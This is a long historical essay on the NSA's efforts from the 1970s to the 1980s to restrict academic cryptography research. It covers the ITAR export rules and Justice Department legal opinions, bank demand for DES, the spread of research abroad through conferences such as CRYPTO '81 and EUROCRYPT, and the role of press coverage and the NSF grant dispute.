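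The list had grown from ten exemptions to thirteen, but the lawyers found that few of the additions helped. One applied only to exporters who had first obtained it in writing from the Office of Munitions Control, which the lawyers said was no different from needing a licence. Another covered American companies sending data to their own American employees overseas. Neither was much use to a university lecturer. In July the lawyers advised the State Department to resolve the remaining constitutional questions before issuing the rules.

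The revision that the State Department issued in December kept both exclusions. Twelve years later the government defended ITAR against a mathematician who wanted to distribute encryption software. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Motion* (1996) argued that the State Department had accepted the Edler court's narrow reading more than eleven years earlier, which would be around the time of the revision. The Justice Department's account of the 1984 draft doesn't mention material handed out freely at open conferences in the United States or basic university research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, but the exclusions covered both by 1996.

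### Did the opinions hold anyone back?

The IEEE had gone ahead with its symposium seven months before the 1978 opinion, so the opinion cannot explain that decision. It also did not bear directly on the National Science Foundation's grants or on the secrecy orders against Davida and Nicolai, which rested on patent law. Of the main events in the dispute, it could have affected only the negotiations over voluntary review and the rewriting of ITAR.

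The opinion didn't embolden researchers either, because they didn't know about it. Press treated it as confidential advice, and neither he nor the Justice Department released it. The House subcommittee put it on the public record in February 1980, 21 months after Harmon signed it. The academics on the study group still had no copies in mid-September 1980, although they had been considering prior restraint since the spring and the NSA had known about the opinion for two years. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that the academics lacked the facts for an informed debate. Cryptographers who published in 1978 and 1979 relied on their own judgement and on university lawyers, without knowing that the government's lawyers agreed with them.

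Any influence must therefore have worked inside the government, where there are some signs of it. In his January 1979 speech, eight months after the opinion, Inman said he knew of "no limitations whatsoever" on publishing private cryptographic work within the United States or on exporting the publications. He also said that the NSA had taken the lead in getting the State Department to clarify ITAR. The NSA's position in May 1980 was nearly as permissive. According to a summary prepared for the study group, the agency held that the rules did not apply to scholarly papers unrelated to specific hardware. Both statements were very different from what Meyer had told the IEEE.

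Inman's concession seems at first to conflict with his testimony that the opinion was wrong. He probably thought ITAR was constitutional because he read it narrowly. If the rules didn't cover papers, they didn't restrain anyone from publishing. That reading let the NSA drop the broad one without admitting that it had been unlawful. But the opinion may not have been why the NSA dropped it. Johnson records that NSA staff were already arguing in 1977 about whether ITAR could cover academic work, and the Edler decision also supported a narrow reading.

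The same speech may contain a clearer sign of the opinion's influence. Inman said that any new restriction on publication would have to meet several criteria, "for both policy and legal reasons". He said the rules should be as clear as secrecy allowed, and the government should have to get a court's approval, perhaps from a special court that could protect secrets. These requirements are close to Harmon's two conditions. But Inman did not mention the opinion, and the NSA's lawyers could have found similar requirements in earlier free-speech cases.

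When the subcommittee asked whether the opinion bound the NSA, Inman correctly said it did not. It did not bind the courts either. But the NSA could not prosecute anyone itself. It would have had to persuade the Justice Department to bring a case under a rule that the department's own lawyers had called unconstitutional, and a defendant who learned of the opinion would have cited it in their defense. If the opinion protected researchers, it most plausibly did so by making prosecution harder, but no known document shows the NSA asking for a prosecution or the Justice Department refusing one.

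The Justice Department was not consistent, either. In its 1979 suit to stop a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, the government cited Edler as evidence that courts had upheld prior restraints on technical data. In February 1980, the month the opinion became public, the Commerce Department used its own export rules to get the organisers of a California conference on bubble memories, a new kind of computer memory, to withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. Chinese delegates who had already arrived could attend only if they promised not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc. The Commerce officials responsible either had not seen the Justice Department's reasoning or were not persuaded by it.

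Officials also had practical reasons to leave academics alone. Betac, a contractor studying export controls for the Pentagon, reported in January 1980 that strict enforcement against university researchers would be very difficult and might backfire, so the government needed their voluntary cooperation. A Commerce Department study from early 1980 counted about 1.5 million American scientific and technical reports in 1978 alone, and concluded that monitoring published technical information would cost a great deal and achieve little. It found that reviewing papers before publication would work better, but would cost even more, slow research and raise serious First Amendment questions.

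The government had backed down before over export rules that affected scientists. In the 1950s the Commerce Department made researchers stamp "Export license not required" on unclassified scientific letters going abroad. It relaxed the requirement, then relaxed it again in 1958 after the House Committee on Government Operations took up the scientists' complaints.

The strongest evidence that the opinions mattered concerns the wording of ITAR. The State Department asked for the Justice Department's views on both drafts, and the lawyers concluded that the second was apparently meant to fix the defects they had found in the first. But the opinions were not the only influence on the wording. According to the summary of the 1984 draft, some new exemptions were a response to First Amendment concerns raised by the public. The House Committee on Government Operations had also called for a rewrite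 to satisfy the 1978 opinion, in a report it sent to the House three days after the State Department published its first proposal.

### Could Congress have passed a lawful version?

Pierce argued in 1984, as the Justice Department had, that ITAR was an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptography papers. Much like Harmon, he objected that the rules did not guarantee that a court would review a refusal. He also doubted that Congress had ever authorised the State Department to control publications. Judges often defer to the President on national security, which might have saved ITAR despite its poor procedures, but the case for deference was weak without clear authority from Congress.

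A statute could fix both problems. Pierce proposed that Congress expressly authorise a limited system of review before publication to replace ITAR's control of cryptography papers. He believed this would satisfy the First Amendment and still protect the NSA's secrets.

The argument against him is that better procedures might not have been enough. In its opinion on the Commerce Department's rules, the Office of Legal Counsel said that the government could require a licence only for disclosures "very likely to produce grave harm", such as giving an adversary data with direct military applications. That is stricter than the 1978 opinion, which had suggested that safeguards might make ITAR constitutional without narrowing what it covered. Few mathematics papers would have met the stricter test. The NSA mostly feared that foreign ciphers would gradually improve, and the government would have struggled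 to show a judge that any one paper was very likely to cause that.

Olson suggested that the law could reach much further if Congress or the Commerce Department dropped licensing and instead punished harmful disclosures afterwards. It could cover exporters who knew that their disclosures would probably damage national security, or who intended that result. Anyone unsure could ask the government for advice first, but would not have to. This might have been worse for researchers than it sounds, because a cryptographer who received a warning from the NSA and published anyway would have given prosecutors evidence that he knew the risk.

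So the law did not rule out every form of control, and the NSA knew by early 1979 roughly what a lawful one might look like, but Congress was unwilling to pass it. After the agency's own draft statute had failed, a member of the House introduced H.R. 7331 in May 1980. The bill would have let the Secretary of Defense forbid the publication of information about anything on the munitions list, to prevent its export. It had none of the safeguards that Harmon or Pierce wanted. The House asked the State, Defense and Energy departments for their views in June, and by September none had replied.

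## Banks, business and the market for encryption

Commercial demand may be one reason Congress would not restrict research on codes and the NSA settled for voluntary review. *Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979), written during the dispute, reports that firms and individuals wanted to protect their computer files and electronic messages, and that private researchers took up cryptography to provide that protection. If so, restricting the research would have hurt business.

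But "demand" can mean the equipment firms bought, the sales people expected, or the pressure banks put on officials. These came at different times, so the timing of each needs to be tested separately.

### What was at stake and what firms bought

American banks moved some $400 billion by computer every day, according to a 1982 estimate in *Time* that Pierce quotes. He also reports that one Federal Reserve system alone carried $198 billion. Smid and Branstad (1988) add in *The Data Encryption Standard* that a clearing system for large payments handled about $1.5 trillion a week. Both men worked at the National Bureau of Standards, which had issued DES.

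These totals are weak evidence of how much encryption the banks needed. Pierce found estimates of electronic theft ranging from $100 million to $3 billion a year, but these included embezzlement and credit card fraud, much of which encryption would not have stopped. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, interviewed more than 60 experts for the Commerce Department. Some of the experts said encryption would often add little security, because a thief could more easily bribe an employee than tap a line.

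Firms spent very little on encryption by comparison. Pierce puts American exports of cipher devices at $0.8 million in 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979. Walling and colleagues report that a unit that added DES to an existing system typically cost $1,500 to $3,000 in 1981, so the 1979 exports would have paid for roughly 600 to 1,200 of them. Exports needed licences, however, and domestic sales may have been much larger, though nobody seems to know. In *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (2001), Leech and Chinworth looked for a consistent series of sales figures and found none. The earliest estimate they give for the world market is $695 million, in 1991.

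The best yearly record comes from the Bureau, which tested DES products for correct implementation of the cipher. The table shows Leech and Chinworth's count of the products that passed, alongside the main events in the adoption of DES, most of them taken from Smid and Branstad.

| Year | DES products validated | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 2 | DES takes effect for unclassified federal data |
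| 1978 | 3 | Intel and two other firms validate their first products |
| 1979 | 3 | American Bankers Association issues a standard for protecting customers' PINs |
| 1980 | 3 | The association issues a standard for managing keys |
| 1981 | 3 | American National Standards Institute adopts DES as a voluntary standard |
| 1982 | 3 | The institute issues a PIN standard; the government sets security rules for DES equipment |
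| 1983 | 1 | The Bureau renews DES for five years |
| 1984 | 3 | Chase Manhattan becomes the first bank to validate a product; the Treasury orders authentication of electronic payments |
| 1985 | 1 | Banks gain standards for distributing keys and authenticating retail payments |
| 1986 | 3 | The Treasury Secretary confirms the 1984 order; the NSA announces that it will stop certifying DES products |
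| 1987 | 2 | The Bureau asks whether to keep DES |

The count shows no growth over the decade, but it covers designs rather than units sold, and the tests mainly served firms that wanted federal customers. Atalla, an important early supplier to banks, is missing from the early years. Smid and Branstad give a slightly higher total, 31 validations by early 1988 against Leech and Chinworth's 27 by the end of 1987. They also report that the NSA had endorsed at least 32 pieces of DES equipment under the 1982 security rules. That number is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's figure of more than 400 certified products by 1986, unless the council counted something much broader.

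Sellers of encryption equipment seem to have entered the market before most buyers. Walling and colleagues counted more than two dozen firms offering cryptographic equipment in 1981. In July of that year, Boak told newcomers to the NSA that there had been "no rush to acquire equipments in quantity". He suggested that customers saw less danger than the NSA and others had projected, and that the government had been slow to publish the supporting standards. Inman later also told Corrigan-Gibbs that demand had been weak. Both men worked for the NSA, but Smid and Branstad, who had good reason to advertise the success of DES, also conceded in 1988 that the cryptography industry had not grown rapidly.

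Banks came to rely on DES, first for cash machines and then for large payments. In wholesale banking the greater danger was often that someone would alter a message, for example by changing $1,900 to $9,100, and banks could use DES to detect this even when the message was not secret. The sender encrypts the whole message in a chain, so that each encrypted block depends on everything before it, and attaches the last block to the plain message as a checksum. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a digit, the result will almost certainly not match the checksum.

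In August 1984 the Treasury ordered that its electronic payments use this kind of authentication, immediately in new systems and by 1988 in all systems. The order could have influenced only one of the main decisions about academic research, the revision of the arms export rules four months later, and nothing in the record connects the two.

Leech and Chinworth's estimate of the benefits of DES is weak evidence that demand was strong much earlier, because it does not measure what banks bought. They credit the standard with savings by banks between 1977 and 1982, and put its net value at between $345 million and $1.19 billion in 2000 dollars. Their attempts to survey manufacturers failed, so they worked from published data on banks' operating costs. They assumed that without DES the industry would have taken three to six years to agree on a cipher, and that banks would meanwhile have made fewer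 cheap electronic transactions. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, and officials in 1977 could not have known it.

Actual sales of encryption were therefore too small at the time to explain why academic cryptography escaped NSA control. The market was tiny when the IEEE held its symposium and when the government withdrew the secrecy orders, and it was apparently still small when the NSA accepted voluntary review.

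### The demand that people expected

People already expected a large market for encryption before the dispute began. In the early 1970s, IBM and a few other firms were developing encryption for banks, partly for cash machines. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) attributes this work to the coming use of computers in everyday dealings with consumers. IBM then agreed to let other firms use its cipher for free. Leech and Chinworth report that some people at IBM compared the cipher to the seat belt, reasoning that if everyone had it, customers would feel safe and the whole industry would grow. IBM also hoped to sell a chip it had that could run the cipher efficiently.

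The Privacy Act of 1974 gave federal agencies a legal reason to buy encryption by requiring them to protect the information they held on citizens. Boak names it among the causes of government interest in encryption, as do Walling and colleagues. The Act can't have started the search for a standard, because the Bureau had first asked for ciphers in May 1973. It applied to government records, so it gave banks no new duty.

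Government warnings about Soviet eavesdropping raised expectations of demand further. Kahn cites a study for the White House that found that equipment to intercept telephone calls on microwave links cost around $60,000. He also repeats a report that the Soviet Union had used American grain dealers' calls to its advantage in a large purchase. According to Landau, the NSA told IBM in the 1970s that Soviet agents were listening to its executives on the company's private network. Boak's remark that customers worried less than the NSA had projected fits this history, because some of the expected demand came from the agency's own view of the threat.

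Hellman used this expected demand to argue for free publication. Walling and colleagues cite a 1978 version of his argument, which held that restraints on research would deprive Americans of products that could improve their privacy and personal security, and even national security. This version was broader than the one he had given Stanford's lawyer.

His argument rested on expected demand, not on how many cipher machines firms were already buying. University researchers, for example, had published the idea of public-key cryptography before any company had a product to sell. A ban on such papers could have deprived businesses of an invention they did not yet know they wanted. Expected demand was therefore tied directly to academic research, unlike sales of DES equipment.

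Expected demand also passes the timing test, since people were predicting the market before October 1977 and throughout the later decisions. The prediction clearly helped persuade the government to adopt DES, which gave university researchers a cipher to study. Its effect on officials' views about academic papers is harder to show. The main evidence is Inman's late recollection that professors in California had convinced him of the need for encryption, and Johnson's explanation of why the NSA's draft law failed.

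Walling and colleagues made the clearest written case from the time. They recommended that the government weigh civilian needs against the NSA's concerns and avoid using the arms export rules to restrict scientific talks and technical publications. By the time they published in June 1981, the study group had already rejected compulsory review, and the State Department had told authors more than a year earlier that they did not need approval to publish. The recommendation came early enough to influence the NSA's acceptance of voluntary review and the 1984 revision of the rules, but no known document shows that it affected either. Walling and colleagues also admitted that they could not measure the benefits they predicted.

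### The banks' defence of DES

Banks and other businesses eventually opposed the NSA over its plan to replace DES. In 1984 the agency began a programme to supply new ciphers of its own design for classified and unclassified information. It reasoned that DES had been public for years and that its growing use made it a more attractive target. The new ciphers would be secret, and approved manufacturers would build them into chips with a protective coating to prevent anyone from learning the design by taking a chip apart. In 1986 the NSA announced that from 1988 it would no longer certify DES products for government use.

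Smid and Branstad set out the commercial objections:

- Only approved firms could make the equipment, which might raise prices.
- A software version would reveal the cipher, so the NSA would not allow one.
- Foreign manufacturers would probably not get the design, so an American bank might be unable to encrypt a message all the way to a bank abroad.
- It was unclear whether customers could choose their own keys or would have to use keys from the NSA.

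The Bureau had its own standard to defend, but others shared these worries. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described similar concerns, including a fear in industry that the new designs might let the NSA eavesdrop on companies.

In March 1987 the Bureau asked whether it should renew DES, withdraw it, or limit it to uses such as electronic payments. It received 33 comments, 12 from federal agencies and the rest from the private sector, including the American Bankers Association. Thirty-one favoured renewal. Of the other two, one had no comment but did not object, and one wanted to keep DES for financial transactions only. Many respondents said they had no adequate alternative. The Secretary of Commerce renewed the standard for another five years.

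This looks like a victory for the users of DES, though the banks weren't solely responsible. Federal agencies sent more than a third of the comments, and some had large investments in DES, such as the Justice Department, which was installing 20,000 DES radios. But the review came more than two years after the last of the main decisions on academic research, so it can't explain them.

The little evidence from the 1970s suggests that expected resistance from banks was not why officials held back earlier. In the main technical dispute of the time, over the key length of the proposed standard, business mostly accepted the government's choice despite the academics' objections. In 1976 the Bureau held two workshops on the standard and invited manufacturers, likely users and critics. Hellman and Diffie wanted a longer key. Users and manufacturers agreed that a longer key would have cost little more,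 but they considered the proposed one adequate for 10 to 15 years. Manufacturers said they needed a standard to justify their costs, and users wanted the argument settled so that they could protect their data. There was also concern that a change might make the equipment impossible to export.

### Why banks could do without academic papers

A bank needs to use the same cipher as the banks it deals with, and it needs some assurance that the cipher is safe. DES met both needs without any contribution from a university journal. IBM designed it, the NSA evaluated it, and the Bureau published it. EDP Analyzer (1978), a newsletter on business computing, advised that an organisation generally had "no good way" to determine a cipher's strength with its own resources. Smid and Branstad say that private firms adopted DES partly because government endorsement implied an approved degree of security.

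The academics' main criticism of DES was also less alarming to banks than to people worried about governments, because ordinary thieves had much cheaper ways to rob a bank than breaking the cipher. In October 1975 Hellman wrote to the Bureau that DES was "probably secure against commercial assault" but might be extremely vulnerable to an intelligence agency. He described a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, that could go through all 2^56 keys in about 20 hours. He thought it would cost about $20 million to build.

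The NSA could therefore tolerate the sale of DES equipment and still try to restrict papers, so satisfying the banks would not have settled the dispute over publication. Boak said in 1981 that commercial equipment was not the agency's biggest problem, because export controls covered it and manufacturers usually had little interest in publishing methods of attack. He was more worried about the professors, who wanted to publish whatever they found.

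The strongest argument on the other side is that customers trusted DES partly because outsiders had attacked it without success. Smid and Branstad list the fact that no one had demonstrated a fundamental weakness in DES as one of the two main reasons it was accepted. That record would have meant much less if researchers had been forbidden to report a weakness. Walling and colleagues also found that some customers, especially of products for international use, wanted to evaluate a cipher independently and "in an atmosphere that is open and above suspicion", so one government-approved cipher would not have satisfied them.

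Open research was therefore useful to business, but business could have had much of the benefit under a more restrictive system. The Bureau could have kept inviting selected mathematicians to examine DES, as it did in 1976. Or the NSA could have reviewed every paper and blocked only a few, since it had objected to very few in the voluntary trial. Even the NSA's failed draft law would have left banks with a cipher that was already in print. The law might have deprived them of later inventions such as digital signatures, but few bankers would have noticed at the time because the bank standards of the early 1980s relied on DES.

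## Conference and publication records: how far research had spread abroad

Restricting American papers had become pointless only if foreign researchers could make comparable discoveries and were willing to publish them. Evidence that American results were circulating abroad does not show this, because a foreign ministry could copy a published cipher without employing anyone who could have invented it. If the Americans had not published, the ministry would have had nothing to copy.

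### Requests for the RSA report

In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, and its inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped, self-addressed envelope to MIT. They received 7,000 requests, according to Steven Levy's 2001 book *Crypto*, which Corrigan-Gibbs cites. The figure isn't broken down by country. The need for American stamps probably put off some readers abroad, but they could still learn the method from the magazine.

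The article appeared a month after Joseph Meyer's letter and two months before the IEEE's symposium at Cornell. By then nobody could have kept RSA from a foreign government that wanted it, whether or not any foreigner could have invented it. But when Inman objected in 1980 to research that Adleman and Rivest had proposed, the results did not exist yet. Keeping them unpublished might have denied them to foreign governments for years, provided nobody abroad found them first.

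### Secret work in Britain and Switzerland

Staff at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's counterpart to the NSA, found the main public-key methods before the Americans did. James Ellis showed in 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks devised a version of RSA in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman published two years later. GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997. The NSA probably knew of the work, since according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified" before it was published.

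GCHQ's work is good evidence that foreigners could make the discovery, but GCHQ did not publish it. Britain was an ally with its own interest in reading other countries' messages. Walling and colleagues report that it required users to register their keys with the government before encrypting anything sent over the national telephone network. An NSA official who knew about GCHQ's work might have concluded that Soviet mathematicians could find the same methods and that keeping American academics silent would achieve little, but no known document shows that anyone at the agency did.

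Swiss firms also had long experience with codes. Crypto AG had sold cipher machines since the 1950s, and by 1981 it exported to more than ninety countries. Walling and colleagues note that all the foreign suppliers used proprietary ciphers, so their engineers' skill added little to the open literature. Crypto AG was also within American reach, because the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought it in 1970, as the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020.

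### Who came to CRYPTO '81

The first good count of open researchers comes from CRYPTO '81, a conference held in Santa Barbara, California, in August 1981. An attendee kept the registration list, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which grew out of the next year's conference, later put it online. IACR's *Registrants at the first Crypto Conference* lists 102 people, 28 of whom gave affiliations or addresses abroad. The table combines that count with the talks in IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings*. It includes an informal session for late additions but leaves out the closing panel.

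| Where they worked | Registrants | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 8 | 2 |
| Britain | 5 | 4 |
| Israel | 5 | 3 |
| Sweden | 3 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 0 |
| France | 2 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 1 |
| West Germany | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 73 | 30 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 |

Foreigners gave 13 of the 43 talks, a fairly large share for a meeting in California. But five of the 13 were in the informal session, and the organisers did not have any of the papers refereed, so the count is little guide to their quality. Sorting people by country is also rough. Diffie counts as American here because he worked in Palo Alto, but his employer was the research arm of a Canadian telephone company.

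Some of the foreign talks were on practical cipher design. Donald Davies, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, described regularities in DES. John Gordon, of Hatfield Polytechnic, discussed how to design substitution boxes. These are tables in a cipher like DES that replace one group of digits with another and make the cipher hard to solve with algebra. Davies worked at a government laboratory, so Britain allowed open research on DES while keeping GCHQ's discoveries secret.

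None of the 28 came from the Soviet bloc, Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The list is therefore no evidence that the Third World governments that concerned G Group had anyone who could design a good cipher. An engineer in Sweden could have taught them by publishing, just as an American could, but the NSA might have hoped that friendly governments would restrain their researchers if Washington restrained its own.

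The NSA sent at least three people to Santa Barbara, including Larry Hatch, who spoke about an agency programme in a session partly on funding, and Melville Klein, who joined Diffie on a panel about national and commercial security. Two engineers from Bell Laboratories described high-speed hardware for a public-key cipher to an audience that was more than a quarter foreign. Under the State Department's February 1980 guidance, telling foreigners about unpublished technical data of this kind could still require approval, but there is no evidence that the NSA's representatives objected.

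### A European research community

In the spring of 1982 Thomas Beth, of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, held a workshop at Burg Feuerstein in Bavaria. *System Security*, Dagstuhl's page for a 1992 seminar that Beth helped to organise, calls it the first open research meeting on cryptography in Europe. The workshop became the first of the EUROCRYPT conferences. In its proceedings, *Cryptography*, Beth (1983) counted 76 participants from 14 nations.

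Americans were a small minority of the authors at the 1982 EUROCRYPT workshop. Of the 26 articles in dblp's bibliographic listing, *Cryptography Workshop (EUROCRYPT) 1982*, one was by Alan Konheim, who worked in California, and another was by Neil Sloane of Bell Laboratories. Nearly all the rest appear to have come from Europe. Two Hungarians, László Györfi and István Kerekes, contributed a paper from the Soviet bloc, though it was about sharing a communications channel rather than ciphers.

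Europeans were by then doing their own research, but much of it concerned American inventions. The proceedings had three papers on DES, two on a public-key scheme by Merkle and Hellman, and four in a section on RSA, which together made up more than a third of the volume. Without the American publications of 1976 to 1978, many of these authors would have had to work on something else, and some might never have taken up cryptography. Research therefore spread partly because the NSA failed to stop those publications.

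IACR came slightly later. David Chaum, who organised CRYPTO '82, proposed an international association in his opening remarks that August. In a report from the time, included in *Accounts of IACR Formation*, David Kahn wrote that so many conferences had taken place close together that some coordination seemed useful. Only one of the planning committee's seven members, Henry Beker of the British firm Racal, worked abroad. The committee planned a European meeting for March 1983, which became EUROCRYPT '83 in Udine, Italy.

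IACR's leadership soon became more international. Everyone it lists as a director or president in 1983 worked in the United States, but of the six directors who joined in 1984, all but Rivest were Europeans. IACR warns that its list is incomplete, so the early board may have been less American than it looks.

### Researchers who moved

Adi Shamir was at MIT when he helped to invent RSA, but he came to CRYPTO '81 from the Weizmann Institute in Israel. He gave the first talk on the programme, on generating sequences of digits that an eavesdropper cannot predict. Walling and colleagues still listed him at MIT in June 1981, perhaps because they had interviewed him some time earlier. Shamir was an Israeli going home, and nothing suggests that he left because of the NSA. After he left, however, the agency could no longer reach his work through the National Science Foundation's grants. His move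 shows that a restriction on American universities could have done little to stop people who already knew the subject from continuing their research abroad.

James Massey, an American expert on the mathematics of communication, moved to Zurich in 1980 and co-wrote one of the papers at Burg Feuerstein. He became president of IACR in 1986.

Students may have done more than professors to spread research abroad. Experts told Walling and colleagues that foreign ability to develop new cryptography was "significantly behind that of the United States, but is closing fast", particularly because foreigners were studying computer science and mathematics at American universities. Walling and colleagues also found that Americans had written most of the dozens of papers from the previous five years. They could not say how quickly foreign suppliers would fill the gap if the United States held back its own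 work.

They warned that controls might send research abroad. The Patent Office could impose a secrecy order on an American's invention while granting a foreigner a patent for an identical one. An international company could avoid the problem by moving its computer security research overseas.

### Did the spread cause the retreat?

The table sets the main evidence of foreign research beside the decisions it might explain.

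| Date | Research and results abroad | Decisions about American research |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | GCHQ finds public-key methods in secret | |
| August–October 1977 | RSA appears in *Scientific American* and readers request the report | The IEEE goes ahead with its symposium |
| 1978 | | The government withdraws two secrecy orders |
| December 1980 to September 1981 | Shamir is in Israel by August 1981; foreigners give 13 of 43 talks at CRYPTO '81 | The National Science Foundation funds Adleman and Rivest; the study group proposes voluntary review |
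| March–April 1982 | Researchers from 14 nations meet at Burg Feuerstein | The NSA has accepted voluntary review by April |
| August 1982 to December 1984 | Researchers form IACR; Europeans join its board | The State Department revises the arms export rules |

The conferences came too late to explain the decisions of 1977 and 1978. Some of the foreign researchers must have started work before 1981, so officials could have noticed them earlier, but no comparable conference list exists for those years. Foreign researchers were clearly present by the time the NSA accepted voluntary review, but by then the agency's draft law had failed and Inman had spent more than two years seeking an agreement with the universities.

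The explanation also lacks a mechanism, because no official of the time is known to have cited foreign research as a reason to leave American researchers alone. Neither Boak nor Johnson mentions such an argument, and Inman's 1979 warning about spreading knowledge of codes would have made little sense if foreigners were about to publish the same things anyway. Someone may still have made the argument in a document that remains secret.

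Walling and colleagues came closest, recommending export controls on technical data only when it would transfer manufacturing know-how clearly better than what was available abroad. But they were contractors, and the Commerce Department printed a notice that their views were not necessarily its own.

The spread of research probably made the outcome hard to reverse. A ban in 1978 might have slowed the whole field, since Americans were writing most of the papers and foreigners were learning from them. By 1985 the Europeans had an annual conference and seats on the association's board, and could have kept studying DES and RSA without American help. A new ban would still have deprived the field of most of its leading researchers, but it would no longer have prevented papers on the subject from being published.

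## Newspapers, Congress and a divided government

Foreign research gave officials little reason to leave American cryptographers alone. Bad publicity is a more promising explanation, because Johnson, Inman and Hellman all mention it. Technology's Stories argues that the NSA, with no statute to support it, found it nearly impossible to withstand a public outcry over free speech. If so, the coverage should have come before the agency's retreats, and a decision-maker should have reacted to it. Publicity may have had a smaller effect, only helping officials who already disagreed with the agency.

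### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

Someone told reporters about Joseph Meyer's July 1977 letter to the IEEE. Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata of the journal *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Shapley wrote that the agency was harassing scientists. According to Johnson, she suspected it of using Meyer to deliver an official message it could later disown. The *New York Times* covered the letter too.

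Congress reacted quickly. In late 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began a classified study, citing the allegations of harassment as one reason. In its April 1978 summary, the committee reported no direct or indirect harassment, though it conceded that vague rules could discourage scholarly work. That same month, the NSA had a secrecy order placed on George Davida's encryption device, as the House Committee on Government Operations later pointed out.

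Davida's case is the clearest evidence that press coverage changed a decision. Inman told *Science* in October 1978 that he had learned of the order through the press. Middle managers had requested it, and the agency had no system for challenging them. He said he then had a committee of senior officials review all such requests, and it found this order unwarranted because the material was already in the open literature.

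Inman's chronology is a little odd, because he also said that Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler went through the new procedure, yet both orders date from April. Newspapers may not have been the only pressure on him, since he discussed the case by telephone with Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum. An order covering published material would also have been hard to defend for long. Still, reporters seem to have told Inman something his own staff had not. Reporters could not have done the same for Nicolai, because Inman had approved that order himself.

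By March 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. It had rescinded 62 in one recent year. Publicity may have encouraged this, but the agency also faced a legal deadline. Under an act that took effect in September 1978, orders more than a year old would lapse six months later unless the government formally renewed them.

Inman gave the October interview in response to the controversy, and it was the first by an NSA director. He said he wanted a discussion of what could be done between the extremes of "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom". In his speech the following January, he recalled that the agency had until recently "enjoyed the luxury of relative obscurity", and he answered the main public accusations one by one. Although the coverage had changed how the agency dealt with the public, it had not yet changed the agency's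 aims, and Inman indicated in the October interview that he would like powers similar to those the government had over atomic research.

### The blocked grant

On August 14, 1980, Bruce Barnes of the NSF phoned Leonard Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When Adleman pressed him for a reason, Barnes called it an "interagency matter". Inman phoned the next day and explained that the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman described the arrangement to *Science* as a "very frightening collusion between agencies". The *Times* ran the story on its front page on August 27, crediting a *Science* article dated August 29.

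Donald Langenberg, the foundation's acting director, told *Science* that it was still trying to work out a policy. According to the National Academies, he announced one on November 6, ten weeks after the *Times* story, when he wrote to *Science* and *Nature* promising that the foundation would keep supporting cryptography research while coordinating with the NSA. Adleman got his grant in December.

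The foundation had been less firm in private. In 1978 its director, Richard Atkinson, proposed that the NSA pay for some research itself. He had in mind perhaps $2–3 million, and wrote that the foundation's own support "would undoubtedly be shifted". Inman replied that the idea of taking over much of the work was "most attractive", and Atkinson wrote again in December to ask about progress. The House Committee on Government Operations found no sign in this correspondence that the foundation was willing to give up the field, but Atkinson's letter reads like at least a partial offer to do so.

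Some of his staff had resisted from the start. When two NSA officials visited in the spring of 1977, before Meyer wrote his letter, Fred Weingarten, an NSF programme director, told them that he would not accept secret reviews, in which the NSA would advise rejecting a proposal without giving its reasons. Afterwards he wrote that giving the agency such a large domestic responsibility needed serious debate at higher levels than "peanuts like me". One of the visitors then thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, promptly recorded that he had not agreed to this.

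Some NSF officials wanted to keep the NSA at a distance, but the director was ready to let it take over part of the work. The press coverage in August 1980 probably strengthened those officials' position, because the foundation could no longer hand over grants quietly, but they had first objected three years earlier.

### Pressure without publicity

Corrigan-Gibbs writes that Hellman and other researchers realised they could win the debate as long as it took place in public. Newspapers sympathised more easily with passionate academics than with a secretive agency, and reporters and researchers shared an interest in free speech. Hellman remembered supportive editorials in the *Times* and elsewhere.

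A letter to Preyer's House subcommittee, which was studying government secrecy, shows what could happen in private. The aptly named Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who helped to found and edit the journal *Cryptologia*, wrote in March 1980 that NSA officials had kept three articles out of it in three years:

- Robert Morris of Bell Laboratories withdrew an accepted article on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, apparently after a visit from the agency.
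- Scientists at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, withdrew their offer of a paper on prime numbers after someone put pressure on their superiors.
- Deavours held back his own 100-page paper on how the Poles had solved Germany's Enigma cipher before the Second World War. He had sent it to the NSA for comment, and about three months later an official telephoned to say that publishing it "would hurt us".

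Deavours told the subcommittee's staff that he was willing to stay silent but "wanted a decent reason". His evidence on the other two articles is second-hand, and Sandia's scientists had to consider their government employer. But none of the three cases became a public controversy like Davida's, and the NSA got what it wanted each time, which fits Hellman's view fairly well.

### The Commerce Department as a rival

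Press coverage could also reach officials outside the NSA who had their own role in cryptography policy. The Commerce Department's role came from PD-24, President Carter's directive of November 1977, which also made it responsible for helping businesses protect their communications. In a February 1979 statement, the White House acknowledged that the Commerce Department's role would overlap with that of the Defense Department, the NSA's parent.

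Carter's administration was worried about foreign eavesdropping and had begun the review that led to PD-24 before Meyer wrote his letter, so newspapers did not bring about the directive. The State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Subcommittee Meeting* record the first discussion of how to carry out the directive. Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, began with a summary of Soviet activities.

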